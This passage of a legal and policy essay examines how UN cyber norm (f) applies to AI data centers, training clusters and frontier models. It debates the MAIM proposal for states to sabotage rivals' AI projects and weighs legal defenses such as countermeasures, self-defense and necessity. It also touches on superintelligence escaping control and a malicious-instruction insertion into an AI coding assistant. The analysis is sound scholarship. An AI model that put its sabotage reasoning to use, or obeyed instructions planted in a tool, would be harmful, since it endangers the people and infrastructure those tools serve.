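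The host state would have more trouble showing that the data center was critical infrastructure. If norm (f) protects only designated infrastructure, it does not apply here. If a facility can also qualify by its function, the host could point to the postponed hospital procedures. It would need records from the operator and the hospitals to show what was running in the data center, and commercial confidentiality might delay their publication. A country with a public list of critical infrastructure could skip most of that work.

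#### The outage lasts ten minutes

Now suppose the operator restores the cooling after ten minutes, staff restart the servers that shut down, and hospitals wait a little longer for their scans. Canada would very likely see no violation of sovereignty, since this resembles its example of a reboot. Germany excludes effects below its threshold. France would treat the intrusion alone as a violation.

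Norm (f) has no minimum duration. A deliberate ten-minute outage impairs services to the public in the ordinary sense of "impairs". On the French view, all six conditions are met and the foreign state has disregarded a UN norm, even though most people would blame the interruption on their internet connection. On the Canadian view, the norm does not apply. The norm relies on international law to exclude trivial incidents, so how well it excludes them depends on the legal test a government applies.

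The length of an outage is also an unreliable measure of its seriousness. Ten minutes could be dangerous if the models help dispatchers send ambulances, and Canada would then consider the risk to patients. Canada also accepts that several operations can together amount to a violation even if none would alone, so an intelligence service that switched off the cooling for ten minutes every night for a month could not defend each outage separately.

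### Whether norm (f) adds anything

If norm (f) covers only acts that international law already forbids, it does not change whether the 36-hour shutdown is lawful. The CCDCOE scenario concludes that no separate legal duty has emerged that bars states from carrying out cyber operations against one another's critical infrastructure. It notes that such operations are frequent and that states have seldom condemned them specifically, which suggests that states have not accepted a new prohibition. It also cites the experts' choice to write "should" instead of "must" and to limit the norm to conduct contrary to existing obligations.

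The norm does not give the victim a new remedy either. Any government may respond to hostile conduct with lawful but unfriendly measures, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. Countermeasures are normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. The host could use them against the foreign government only if the shutdown had broken a binding rule, and norm (f) is not binding.

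The best reply is that norm (f) marks some breaches as worse than others. This matters most to governments with a broad view of sovereignty. France considers both copying a retailer's emails and shutting down a hospital's computers to be violations, although it assesses how grave each one is. The norm gives every government a shared reason to treat the hospital shutdown as more serious. It adds less for Canada, which already considers how badly an operation disrupted essential services as part of its legal test.

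The norm also helps governments condemn an operation together when they disagree about which rules it broke. It refers to obligations under international law without naming any, so France, Norway and Britain could all cite it against the shutdown while relying on different rules. The European Society of International Law (ESIL) noted that states had already condemned cyber operations as violations of international law without specifying which rules had been broken. That vagueness makes a joint statement easier to write, but it leaves the accused government unsure what it is supposed to have done wrong, and other governments learn little about where the limits are.

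Some evidence suggests that the norm is influencing how states read the law itself. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* treats a state cyber operation as a violation of sovereignty if it disrupts infrastructure with a significant impact on the economy or public health. A footnote there cites norm (f) for comparison. This does not make the norm binding, but if more governments cited it this way, it could gradually help settle which disruptions are unlawful.

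Two other parts of the UN guidance apply without proof of a breach. Norm (h), on requests for help, applies when critical infrastructure is subject to "malicious ICT acts", so the host state could ask for assistance during the outage, before deciding whether there had been a breach. An intelligence service that followed paragraph 46 would have to ask which hospitals depended on the cooling while it could still call off the operation.

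The objection is strongest where governments disagree about the law. A state that shares Britain's view of sovereignty could shut down the data center, deny that it had coerced anyone, and conclude that it had broken no rule of international law and therefore had not disregarded norm (f). The norm would then fail to restrain conduct where a clear expectation would be most useful. The version that the United States once promoted had no condition about international law, so the state could not have used this excuse.

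## Training clusters and proposals to sabotage them

If a foreign state wrecked a training cluster that had no outside customers, or corrupted its work, the attack would not disrupt hospitals or banks that day. Whether norm (f) covered the attack could then depend on the norm's last words, "to provide services to the public". Since 2025, writers on AI strategy have publicly debated whether governments will, or should, threaten this kind of sabotage.

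### Two readings of "services to the public"

Norm (f) covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs" its use and operation "to provide services to the public". The closing phrase may limit only "impairs", so that damage alone is enough (the damage-alone reading), or it may also limit "damages", so that even physical destruction counts only if a service to the public suffers (the public-service reading).

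The grammar supports the damage-alone reading. The phrase follows "use and operation" and explains what they are for. The experts also wrote "critical infrastructure" twice, once for each verb, when they could have written about damaging or impairing infrastructure that serves the public. Other passages in the UN General Assembly's 2021 expert report also fit this reading. Paragraph 46 mentions effects on another state's critical infrastructure and effects on "the delivery of essential public services" as alternatives. Paragraph 10 lists critical information infrastructure separately from infrastructure that provides essential services to the public, and paragraph 43 includes national security among the interests that damage can harm.

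The best textual argument for the public-service reading is the word "otherwise", which suggests that damage is one way of impairing infrastructure and that the closing phrase therefore applies to both verbs. This reading also fits the experts' concern in paragraph 42, which was harm to the population, because a cluster without customers poses little risk of that. It is reasonable but the weaker of the two readings, because it makes the separate mention of damage almost pointless. The experts did not say which reading they intended.

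The table assumes that the cluster counts as critical infrastructure and that the other conditions of norm (f) hold.

| What happens to a training-only cluster | Damage-alone reading | Public-service reading |
|---|---|---|
| An operation destroys chips or power equipment | Covered | Not covered |
| An operation spoils a training run but leaves the machines intact | Covered only if corrupted weights count as damage | Not covered |

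Under the public-service reading, the host of a destroyed cluster could cite only services that the finished model would have provided. A half-built power station presents the same problem, since nobody loses electricity when a saboteur wrecks it. Most governments would surely want a norm on critical infrastructure to protect the power station, which is another reason to prefer the damage-alone reading.

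A spoiled training run is harder to classify. The host could argue that the operation ruined the most valuable thing on the site, the model's weights. But if corrupting data counted as damage, so would nearly every way of impairing a computer system, and the second half of norm (f) would have little left to cover. The size of the loss also depends on when the developer notices the corruption. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so one that notices early loses only the work done since the last sound copy. A developer that never notices may release a faulty model. If hospitals then relied on it, the sabotage would affect the public months later, perhaps in other countries.

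### Whether a cluster stays a training cluster

Both readings are harder to apply because training sites are often not a distinct kind of facility. The advanced chips that developers buy for training can usually run finished models too.

In a March 2025 account of its systems, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek wrote that it used all of one group of machines to answer users' requests during the busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. Over one 24-hour period, the number of chips serving users peaked at 2,224 and averaged about 1,814. That is a small operation compared with the largest training clusters, and few developers publish comparable figures, so it's hard to know how common this daily switching is.

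Owners are probably less able to switch chips from training to serving customers during the largest runs, because interrupting a run for an afternoon would lose a lot of work. Between runs, they have a financial reason to use the chips for customers. Switching chips from inference to training is harder, because machines installed for inference may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs.

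Training also involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a common method of improving a model, the model produces many answers and the training program rewards the better ones. A site could therefore run a model around the clock without serving any customers, and a foreign intelligence agency that detected this activity might wrongly conclude that the site served the public. The agency could also mistake a site that does serve the public for one that only trains models.

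"Training-only" therefore describes what a cluster is doing at a given time better than it describes a type of building. Under the public-service reading, the same machines could gain and lose protection within a day. An owner could also try to gain protection by sending some hospital requests to a training site, since norm (f) sets no minimum share of public use. A government that followed paragraph 46 would have to check what depended on the cluster at the time of the operation, and a month-old intelligence report would not be enough.

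### The proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage

The main proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a system of deterrence in which a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

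The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including the state's allies. On this account, governments that understood the situation would not wait for a rival to finish building it.

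Rival states would also have the means to sabotage a training cluster. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most laboratories have weak security. A government that expected sabotage might decide that racing to develop frontier AI was not worth it, so the threat could deter it without being carried out.

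The proposal contains both a prediction and a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the claim that states will behave this way from the claim that a stable version of the arrangement is the safest path available. Hendrycks and colleagues deny in a list of frequently asked questions that they are advocating attacks. They say that states will be tempted to commit sabotage anyway, and that their recommendations are meant to make it less dangerous.

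Several of these recommendations concern civilians. The paper recommends that states build large AI data centers in remote places, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. It also recommends that rivals accept inspections and other forms of transparency, which would reduce the risk of sabotaging a data center that only runs AI services for consumers. This is close to the distinction in norm (f) between infrastructure that serves the public and infrastructure that doesn't. Applying it requires knowing what the chips are doing. If an operator can switch machines between consumer services and training within a day, an annual inspection would reveal little about which sites to spare.

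Another recommendation conflicts with norm (g), which asks states to protect their own critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence works only if the projects remain vulnerable. A government that had listed its training sites as critical infrastructure could hardly claim to protect them appropriately while deliberately leaving them open to foreign intelligence services. It could try to secure the services that hospitals and banks use while leaving its training systems exposed, but this would be difficult where both ran on the same machines.

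### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly questioned whether the arrangement would be stable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organization RAND, Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a threat of physical strikes, but a weaker one to a cyber operation that aims to delay one project, which is the case that concerns norm (f).

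Cyberattacks might not remain the easier option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity could then push a determined rival toward missiles, which norm (f) does not mention.

Another dispute is over what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously, would clearly warrant disruption. Delaney notes that this boundary is fuzzy, since a developer could approach it through many small increases in automation and computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the process has arguably begun, because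 AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. They write that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tried to find the exact limit. But a power grid failure is visible, and there is no similar signal when a laboratory automates a little more of its research. The comparison therefore supports some ambiguity about how a state would respond, but much less about what would trigger the response.

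David Abecassis, writing in *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, shares the proposal's concerns but doubts that it would deter reliably. One of his objections is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections estimate months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

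RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues raised the simpler problem that a state threatened with sabotage loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that the threat would delay the state, but it doesn't settle what happens next. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps".

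In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared the proposal with nuclear deterrence and found it weaker on matters such as visibility, clear red lines and knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja consider knowing the attacker irrelevant, because their scheme relies on stopping a project and would work even if nobody could trace the sabotage. They also argue that the general risk of miscalculation comes from the race for superintelligence, whatever the merits of their proposals. Mazarr answers that a standing threat to attack on ambiguous evidence would increase this risk and leave each side watching the other with near-paranoid intensity.

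Delaney has estimated how likely the prediction is to come true, using a case in which China sabotages American projects. The estimate multiplies a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone, a 60 percent chance that China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. The result is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show that the prediction depends on several uncertain steps. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

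### Whether sabotage could be squared with the norms

Norm (f) covers ICT activity that a state conducts or supports, so it does not cover a threat of sabotage that succeeds without any such activity. A government that carries out the threat has to explain its actions. It may first argue that it did not break international law, since norm (f) covers only unlawful acts.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American legal scholars, made the most detailed case for this position in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI, but stressed that they were not recommending it. They thought such an operation would probably not be a use of force and found no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. They concluded that a carefully designed operation might cross no legal threshold.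 France and other governments that treat any unauthorized access as a violation of sovereignty would disagree.

Deterrence creates a legal problem even under Corn and Jensen's approach. They consider sabotage more likely to be a prohibited intervention if its purpose is to dictate what the other state does. An operation that only slows a rival down might not fit that description. But under the MAIM proposal, sabotage is also meant to send a message that makes a government abandon a policy on technology and defense that it is ordinarily free to choose. The case that the operation is coercive grows stronger as that message becomes clearer.

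#### The cluster is not critical infrastructure

A state that sabotaged a training cluster could argue that a site with no customers is an ordinary industrial asset. It would have to show that the host country had not designated the cluster as critical and that no vital function depended on it. That argument would be hard to make in Britain, which publicly lists data centers as critical infrastructure. In China or the United States, a foreign government might not know whether the authorities had secretly classified the site as critical.

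This defense also fits badly with the reason for the sabotage. A government that attacked a cluster because its output could decide the balance of power would then be arguing that the cluster was of no great importance to its host. The two positions can be reconciled, but only barely, because critical infrastructure is something a society depends on now, while the saboteur fears what the host might be able to do later. But many national definitions of critical infrastructure include national security, and a host could quote the saboteur's own warnings as evidence that the cluster matters to its security.

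#### Countermeasures

Countermeasures must respond to an earlier unlawful act. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, they must also be proportionate to the injury, avoid the use of force and, as far as possible, allow normal legal relations to resume afterward. The injured state should normally first call on the other state to comply.

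Training a powerful model breaks no general rule of international law. Corn and Jensen found that Chinese AI research would in most cases not be a prohibited intervention against the United States, so the United States would usually have no earlier violation to respond to. If a private company runs the project, the saboteur must also show that the state is legally responsible for the company's conduct.

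The saboteur would have a better case if the rival had built its project on stolen model weights. As Kurosaki explained in Lawfare, the French and African Union position lets a state invoke countermeasures over any unauthorized access. The victim of the theft might then argue that disrupting the training run was a proportionate way to make the thief stop using the weights. A treaty limiting AI training could also provide grounds for countermeasures, since a party that secretly exceeded the limit would be in breach, but it would not bind a country that never joined.

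Secrecy is also a problem. Some governments doubt that a state must always give notice before taking a cyber countermeasure. But if a data center fails and no one claims responsibility, the developer may blame bad software, and the other state will not learn from the failure what it is supposed to stop doing.

#### Self-defense

Self-defense can justify force that would otherwise be unlawful, so it matters most if the operation physically destroys the cluster. A state can invoke it only in response to an armed attack, though many governments accept that a state may also act when an attack is imminent, provided its response is necessary and proportionate.

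Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defense and write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". A frightened government might plausibly see it that way, but the legal argument is weak because the ability to attack is different from an attack. Corn and Jensen thought it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force. To justify sabotage as self-defense, a state would need evidence that its rival had decided to use the system against it and that this was the last realistic chance to prevent the attack.

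Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor is a close precedent for an attack on a training cluster. Israel claimed self-defense, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. A training cluster is further from being a weapon than that reactor was, since its owner may intend to use the model in ordinary products such as office software. States have said less about cyber sabotage. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a use of force, but Corn and Jensen noted that no state had asserted this.

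#### Necessity

Necessity is the most natural defense for a state that sabotages a system because it might escape human control, since the defense does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. Under the Commission's articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it harms or of the international community. A state that helped create the danger cannot rely on the defense, and necessity does not excuse a breach of the ban on force.

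If superintelligence threatened human survival, the danger would be extremely grave, but it is harder to show that the danger is imminent. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The evidence on AI does not meet that standard. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasts since then give much earlier dates, but they concern what AI will be able to do, not whether catastrophe would follow. The saboteur would need specific evidence about the project it attacked, such as a failed safety test that the developer had decided to ignore.

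The state would also have to show that negotiation, inspection and better defenses could not have worked. If it was itself racing to build superintelligence, it would have helped to create the peril. This would rule out the necessity defense for the two countries most likely to want it, unless one of them had really stopped. Even a state that met every condition might face an argument about norm (f), because necessity can be understood as excusing a breach without removing the obligation.

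#### A graver danger

A government could drop the legal arguments and say that breaking a voluntary norm is justified when the alternative is much worse. It would then have to persuade other governments, which would expect at least evidence of the danger, an explanation of why milder steps had failed, and proof that the operation spared public services. They would also ask whether it accepted that others could do the same to its own clusters.

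Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of such sabotage, since "norms will adapt to strategic realities". They observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Delaney thinks physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms but calls cyberattacks "already normalized". But frequent cyberattacks are poor evidence that governments have approved an exception. States usually hide or deny these operations, and an exception would need some government to admit to an operation and defend it.

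An exception would also defeat much of the norm's purpose. Christopher Painter, then the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, told senators in May 2015 that the United States wanted peacetime norms because states can use cyber tools below the threshold of force, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Hearing 114-76*. Sabotaging a training run is an operation below that threshold. Paragraph 44 lets the host state decide which infrastructure in its own country is critical, but an exception for dangerous projects would let the attacker override that decision. The target state also might not accept the attacker's justification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if a state attacks American AI infrastructure.

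### Pledges not to sabotage AI projects

Governments could instead make a pledge that protects training clusters directly. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Such a pledge would protect a cluster even if it had no customers, and nobody would have to decide whether the cluster was critical infrastructure or whether corrupted weights counted as damage. It could cover missile strikes as well as malicious code. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and protection against attack.

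Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses rivals' fear that the United States might use a decisive lead to threaten their survival, which gives them a reason for sabotage. A state that believed a rival's next model could end its independence would have little reason to honor a pledge not to sabotage data centers, or to honor norm (f).

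## Frontier models as infrastructure in their own right

A model can become unavailable even when the buildings and chips that run it work normally. Its developer can withdraw it, a government can ban its use, or an intruder can disable the software through which customers reach it. Any of these would leave a hospital that relied on the model without it. Whether a model can itself be critical infrastructure depends partly on what "model" means, because people use the word for a file, a service and sometimes the company behind both.

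### Weights, service and company

A frontier model's weights are a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. Copying the file neither damages it nor interrupts anyone's work.

The service is the model running on those chips, together with the software that receives requests, checks accounts, blocks dangerous questions and returns answers. Customers of a proprietary model, whose developer keeps the weights private, buy access to the service and do not receive the file.

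The company employs the people who repair the service, release new versions and decide who may use it. If an intruder locked its engineers out of their systems, the service might keep running for days, but nobody could fix the next fault.

Attackers can do harm without accessing a model's weights. In July 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, someone slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that developers install on their own computers. The compromised version had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Designating only model weights as critical would not have covered this program.

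### Why a model might qualify

Infrastructure need not be physical. The American definition includes virtual assets, and the General Assembly resolution cited in norm (g) covers "critical information infrastructure", the information systems that connect power grids, banks and hospitals and affect how they operate. A model that reads scans for many hospitals fits that description fairly well. This argument is stronger under norm (g) than under norm (f), which mentions only critical infrastructure. However, the 2021 experts listed attacks on critical information infrastructure among the threats that worried them. Van Benthem, in her EJIL: Talk! post on sovereignty, also wrote of treating "AI tools", and not just the facilities behind them, as critical infrastructure or an essential service.

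The practical argument is that many essential services may come to rely on the same few models. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls this problem "algorithmic monoculture". The group also says that the Food and Drug Administration already uses AI to review drug applications, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to look for abnormalities in medical images, and Customs and Border Protection to analyze border crossings.

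In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to gradually displace human workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in when it fails. Losing this human backup could matter more than the number of users. For example, a hospital can keep working without its model, though more slowly, only if it still employs enough radiologists.

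### Why it might not

A developer can restore an earlier version of a faulty model, load a backup copy onto other machines or send customers to a different model, none of which is possible with a collapsed dam. If the developer has published the model's weights, thousands of organizations may hold copies, and no single failure can make it unavailable to all of them.

These arguments have limits. A backup copy is useless without enough available chips to run it, and a customer of a proprietary model has no copy to load. A replacement model also gives different answers, so a hospital would want to test it before using it to read scans.

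A stronger objection is that much of the AI in essential services is not a frontier model. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, according to a 2024 Treasury report that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites, so they started long before today's frontier models existed. The Transportation Department's tool for predicting flight delays is another narrow system. Both kinds of software would keep running if the leading chatbots failed.

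Even among organizations that had tried general-purpose models, few had built them into their work by 2025. In an MIT study from that year, cited by the same group, 60 percent of the organizations surveyed had evaluated generative AI tools designed for businesses, but only 5 percent had put them into production. Adoption has surely grown since, and programmers were already further ahead. In another 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional developers used AI tools every day, though most of them could presumably still write code by hand, only more slowly.

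### A test of dependence

Counting users can't settle whether a model is critical. Four questions come closer:

1. Who relies on the model? A single emergency service may matter more than a million casual users.
2. What do they use it for? Drafting letters and controlling a water pump are very different uses, even if the same model does both.
3. How fast could they switch? This includes the time needed to find another supplier, get security approval, reconnect software and check the new model's answers.
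4. What fails in the meantime? The answer depends on whether staff can do the work themselves.

A model is critical to a customer if switching takes longer than the customer can safely manage without it. An ambulance dispatcher might manage for minutes, and a ministry's press office for weeks. The model becomes critical to a country when it is critical to enough customers, or to a few whose functions the country can't do without.

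The harm an AI failure causes depends heavily on what the system is used for. In an example from Pendleton and colleagues, the failure of an AI model at a bank may send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water.

Organizations may not be able to switch to an alternative in time, even when one exists. Sellers (2026) reported in *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* that a Microsoft 365 failure in November 2026 lasted more than 12 hours and cut off email for hospitals, courts, state agencies and sheriff's offices. The outage is a useful comparison for AI models because plenty of other email services exist, but few organizations could move to one in an afternoon. Sellers suggested that the bigger risk for insurers might be what employees did to keep working. In an AI outage, for example,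 a nurse might paste patient records into a chatbot that the hospital had never approved.

Whether a model counts as critical under the test can also change within a year. If customers could switch models in an hour, far fewer models would be critical. *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for antitrust enforcement and interoperability requirements to reduce reliance on a few cloud companies. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) recommends that countries diversify their AI suppliers and make systems portable between them.

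### A proprietary model: Claude in 2026

Customers of Anthropic's Claude models lost access twice in 2026, both times because of a US government decision. The two cases provide unusually direct evidence about switching to other models, although neither involved a cyberattack.

#### The federal ban

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already embedded in military platforms.

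By March 2, civilian agencies including the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services had already told employees to stop using Claude and switch to models from rivals such as OpenAI and Google, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). NASA and the Office of Personnel Management told FedScoop that they had stopped using Claude or planned to.

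The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and asked employees who had built their own tools on Claude to move them by March 6. Defense One (2026) reported that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. That made the chatbot less useful to diplomats asking about recent events, but the department could still issue passports and run embassies. Claude was therefore useful to the State Department but not critical under the dependence test.

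The Pentagon is a harder case. Anthropic was one of the few AI companies allowed to operate in classified settings (Fortune, 2026), so the military had fewer substitutes. On March 4, five days after the order, a Washington Post headline called Claude "central" to the American campaign in Iran (cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation). A sudden outage at that point might have disrupted military operations. The six-month period is weaker evidence than it seems, because Trump set it as a deadline and it doesn't measure how long the Pentagon would need in an emergency. The Pentagon could also keep using Claude while it prepared a replacement, but the victim of a cyberattack would lose access immediately.

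#### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had powerful cybersecurity abilities and was open only to selected users, while Fable 5 was a more restricted version for general release. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

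Three days later, about 100 cybersecurity professionals published an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. They argued that the decision had taken the best models away from people who defend networks (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). By June 27, the commerce secretary had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

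The letter is good evidence that experts valued the models, but the episode provides little evidence about long-term dependence. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, dated their debut to about three weeks before July 1, so customers had had them for only a few days, too short a time for almost anyone to build an essential service on them. Defenders could fall back on older Claude models or other companies' products, and Stan described a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, as filling the gap. Slower searches for software flaws could eventually let an attacker into a hospital, but that is different from a hospital immediately losing a service.

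The case would be different for a model that had been in use for two years, especially if its developer could withdraw it in an evening. Both episodes show that a customer can lose a model completely while its weights and the data centers remain intact, but neither shows that any Claude model was critical to civilian services in 2026.

### An open-weight model

Open weights can spare users from switching models during an outage. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines to summarize patient records. An outage at the developer may not affect the hospital. If the hospital's own machines fail, it can rent chips elsewhere and load the same weights, so it doesn't have to check a different model's answers before using them.

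DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its main models and also runs them for the public. An operation that shut down DeepSeek's service would cut off people who use its app, but not a company in another country that runs its own copy. Even if DeepSeek closed, other engineers could maintain and adapt the models they already had.

But many organizations that choose an open-weight model don't run it themselves. A small clinic without the chips or staff to do so may buy access from a cloud company. The clinic then depends on the company much as it would on the developer of a proprietary model, except that it could move the same model to another host. How quickly it could switch depends on its contracts and on whether the new host has spare chips. If thousands of clinics used the same host, the host's service could be critical even though the model was not.

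Running separate copies of an open-weight model protects users from an outage, but not from a flaw that every copy shares. If the model misreads a particular kind of scan, all the hospitals that run it will make the same mistake. They might not notice soon, because people tend to check less carefully when a machine has already given an answer, as a 2012 review of 74 studies found.

The first question on the list is also harder to answer for open-weight models. The developer of a proprietary model knows its customers and could tell a government which of them are hospitals. Nobody has a full list of who runs a downloaded model, so a government would have to ask hospitals whether they use it.

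### Proposals to give models or developers critical status

The fullest proposal is the American one for an AI sector that would include model weights and their developers. It would cover organizations, facilities and technologies "whose primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly qualify. A bank that adapts a model for its own use probably would not, even if that model mattered more to the public than a small AI company's product. The dependence test would often give the opposite result.

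SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarizes one of the group's arguments, that the United States is particularly exposed because the frontier developers and their computing resources are concentrated there. That concentration is a good reason to protect the companies as well as their buildings.

The American Security Project calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority and would designate only data centers as critical infrastructure. That approach would help if a site lost power, but it would not have helped the State Department in March 2026, when the department lost access to the model even though the computing still worked.

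According to Kurosaki, the June 2026 US executive order makes defending AI systems against cyberattack a priority for federal agencies and treats those systems as critical national infrastructure. But the United States still had its sixteen critical infrastructure sectors in August, so the order looks more like an instruction about defensive priorities than a formal designation of models or developers.

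Pendleton and colleagues concentrate on resilience in the sectors that use AI. They want governments and companies to apply lessons from bringing earlier technologies into critical systems before AI becomes too deeply embedded to fix easily. This approach deals directly with dependence, because a utility with a tested manual backup is safer whether or not anyone lists the model it uses as critical infrastructure.

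*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) argues that industry lobbyists want critical infrastructure status in order to expand funding and surveillance, including exchanges of information about American citizens between AI companies and federal law enforcement. The concern is reasonable, because supporters of designation advertise information sharing as one of its main benefits. But the objection is to measures a government might attach to the status, and norm (f) requires none of them. A government could recognize a model's service as critical without giving the police any new access to data, just as Britain listed data centers without creating legal duties.

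### What norm (f) would cover

The norm's two verbs, "damage" and "impair", apply differently to the model file and the service. The table assumes that hospitals depend on the model, that the model counts as critical infrastructure, and that a foreign state deliberately carries out an unlawful cyber operation.

| Operation | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes one copy of the weights | Little effect if the developer has others | Little effect outside the organization that held it |
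| Disables the developer's login system for a day | Impairment, because hospitals lose access | Impairment only for hospitals that use the developer's own service |
| Locks the developer's engineers out of their systems | No impairment until a fault goes unrepaired | Often none, because others can maintain their copies |

The case for treating a frontier model as critical infrastructure is much stronger for the service that runs the model than for its weights. Hospitals can depend on the service from hour to hour, and an outage interrupts the care they provide to the public. The weights would matter on their own only if a cyber operation destroyed or corrupted every usable copy. That is conceivable for a closely held proprietary model but practically impossible for a popular open-weight one.

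A company can also be critical before its service fails, because customers rely on it to repair and update the model. By designating the company, a state would signal to foreign governments that the company's internal systems matter. Not every break-in there would then count as an impairment, and stealing the developer's payroll records would still fall outside norm (f).

The Pentagon's use of Claude shows that dependence on a model does not guarantee it protection under the UN norms. A model might be essential to military planning and easily pass the dependence test, but an outage that affected only the armed forces would not impair "services to the public". A temporary shutdown would not obviously count as damage.

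Norm (f) also would not cover a repeat of June 2026, when foreign customers lost Fable 5 because the American government gave a legal order to an American company and the company obeyed. No state carried out a cyber operation, so a hospital abroad that had come to depend on the model would have had no complaint under the norm, however long the suspension lasted.

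## Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

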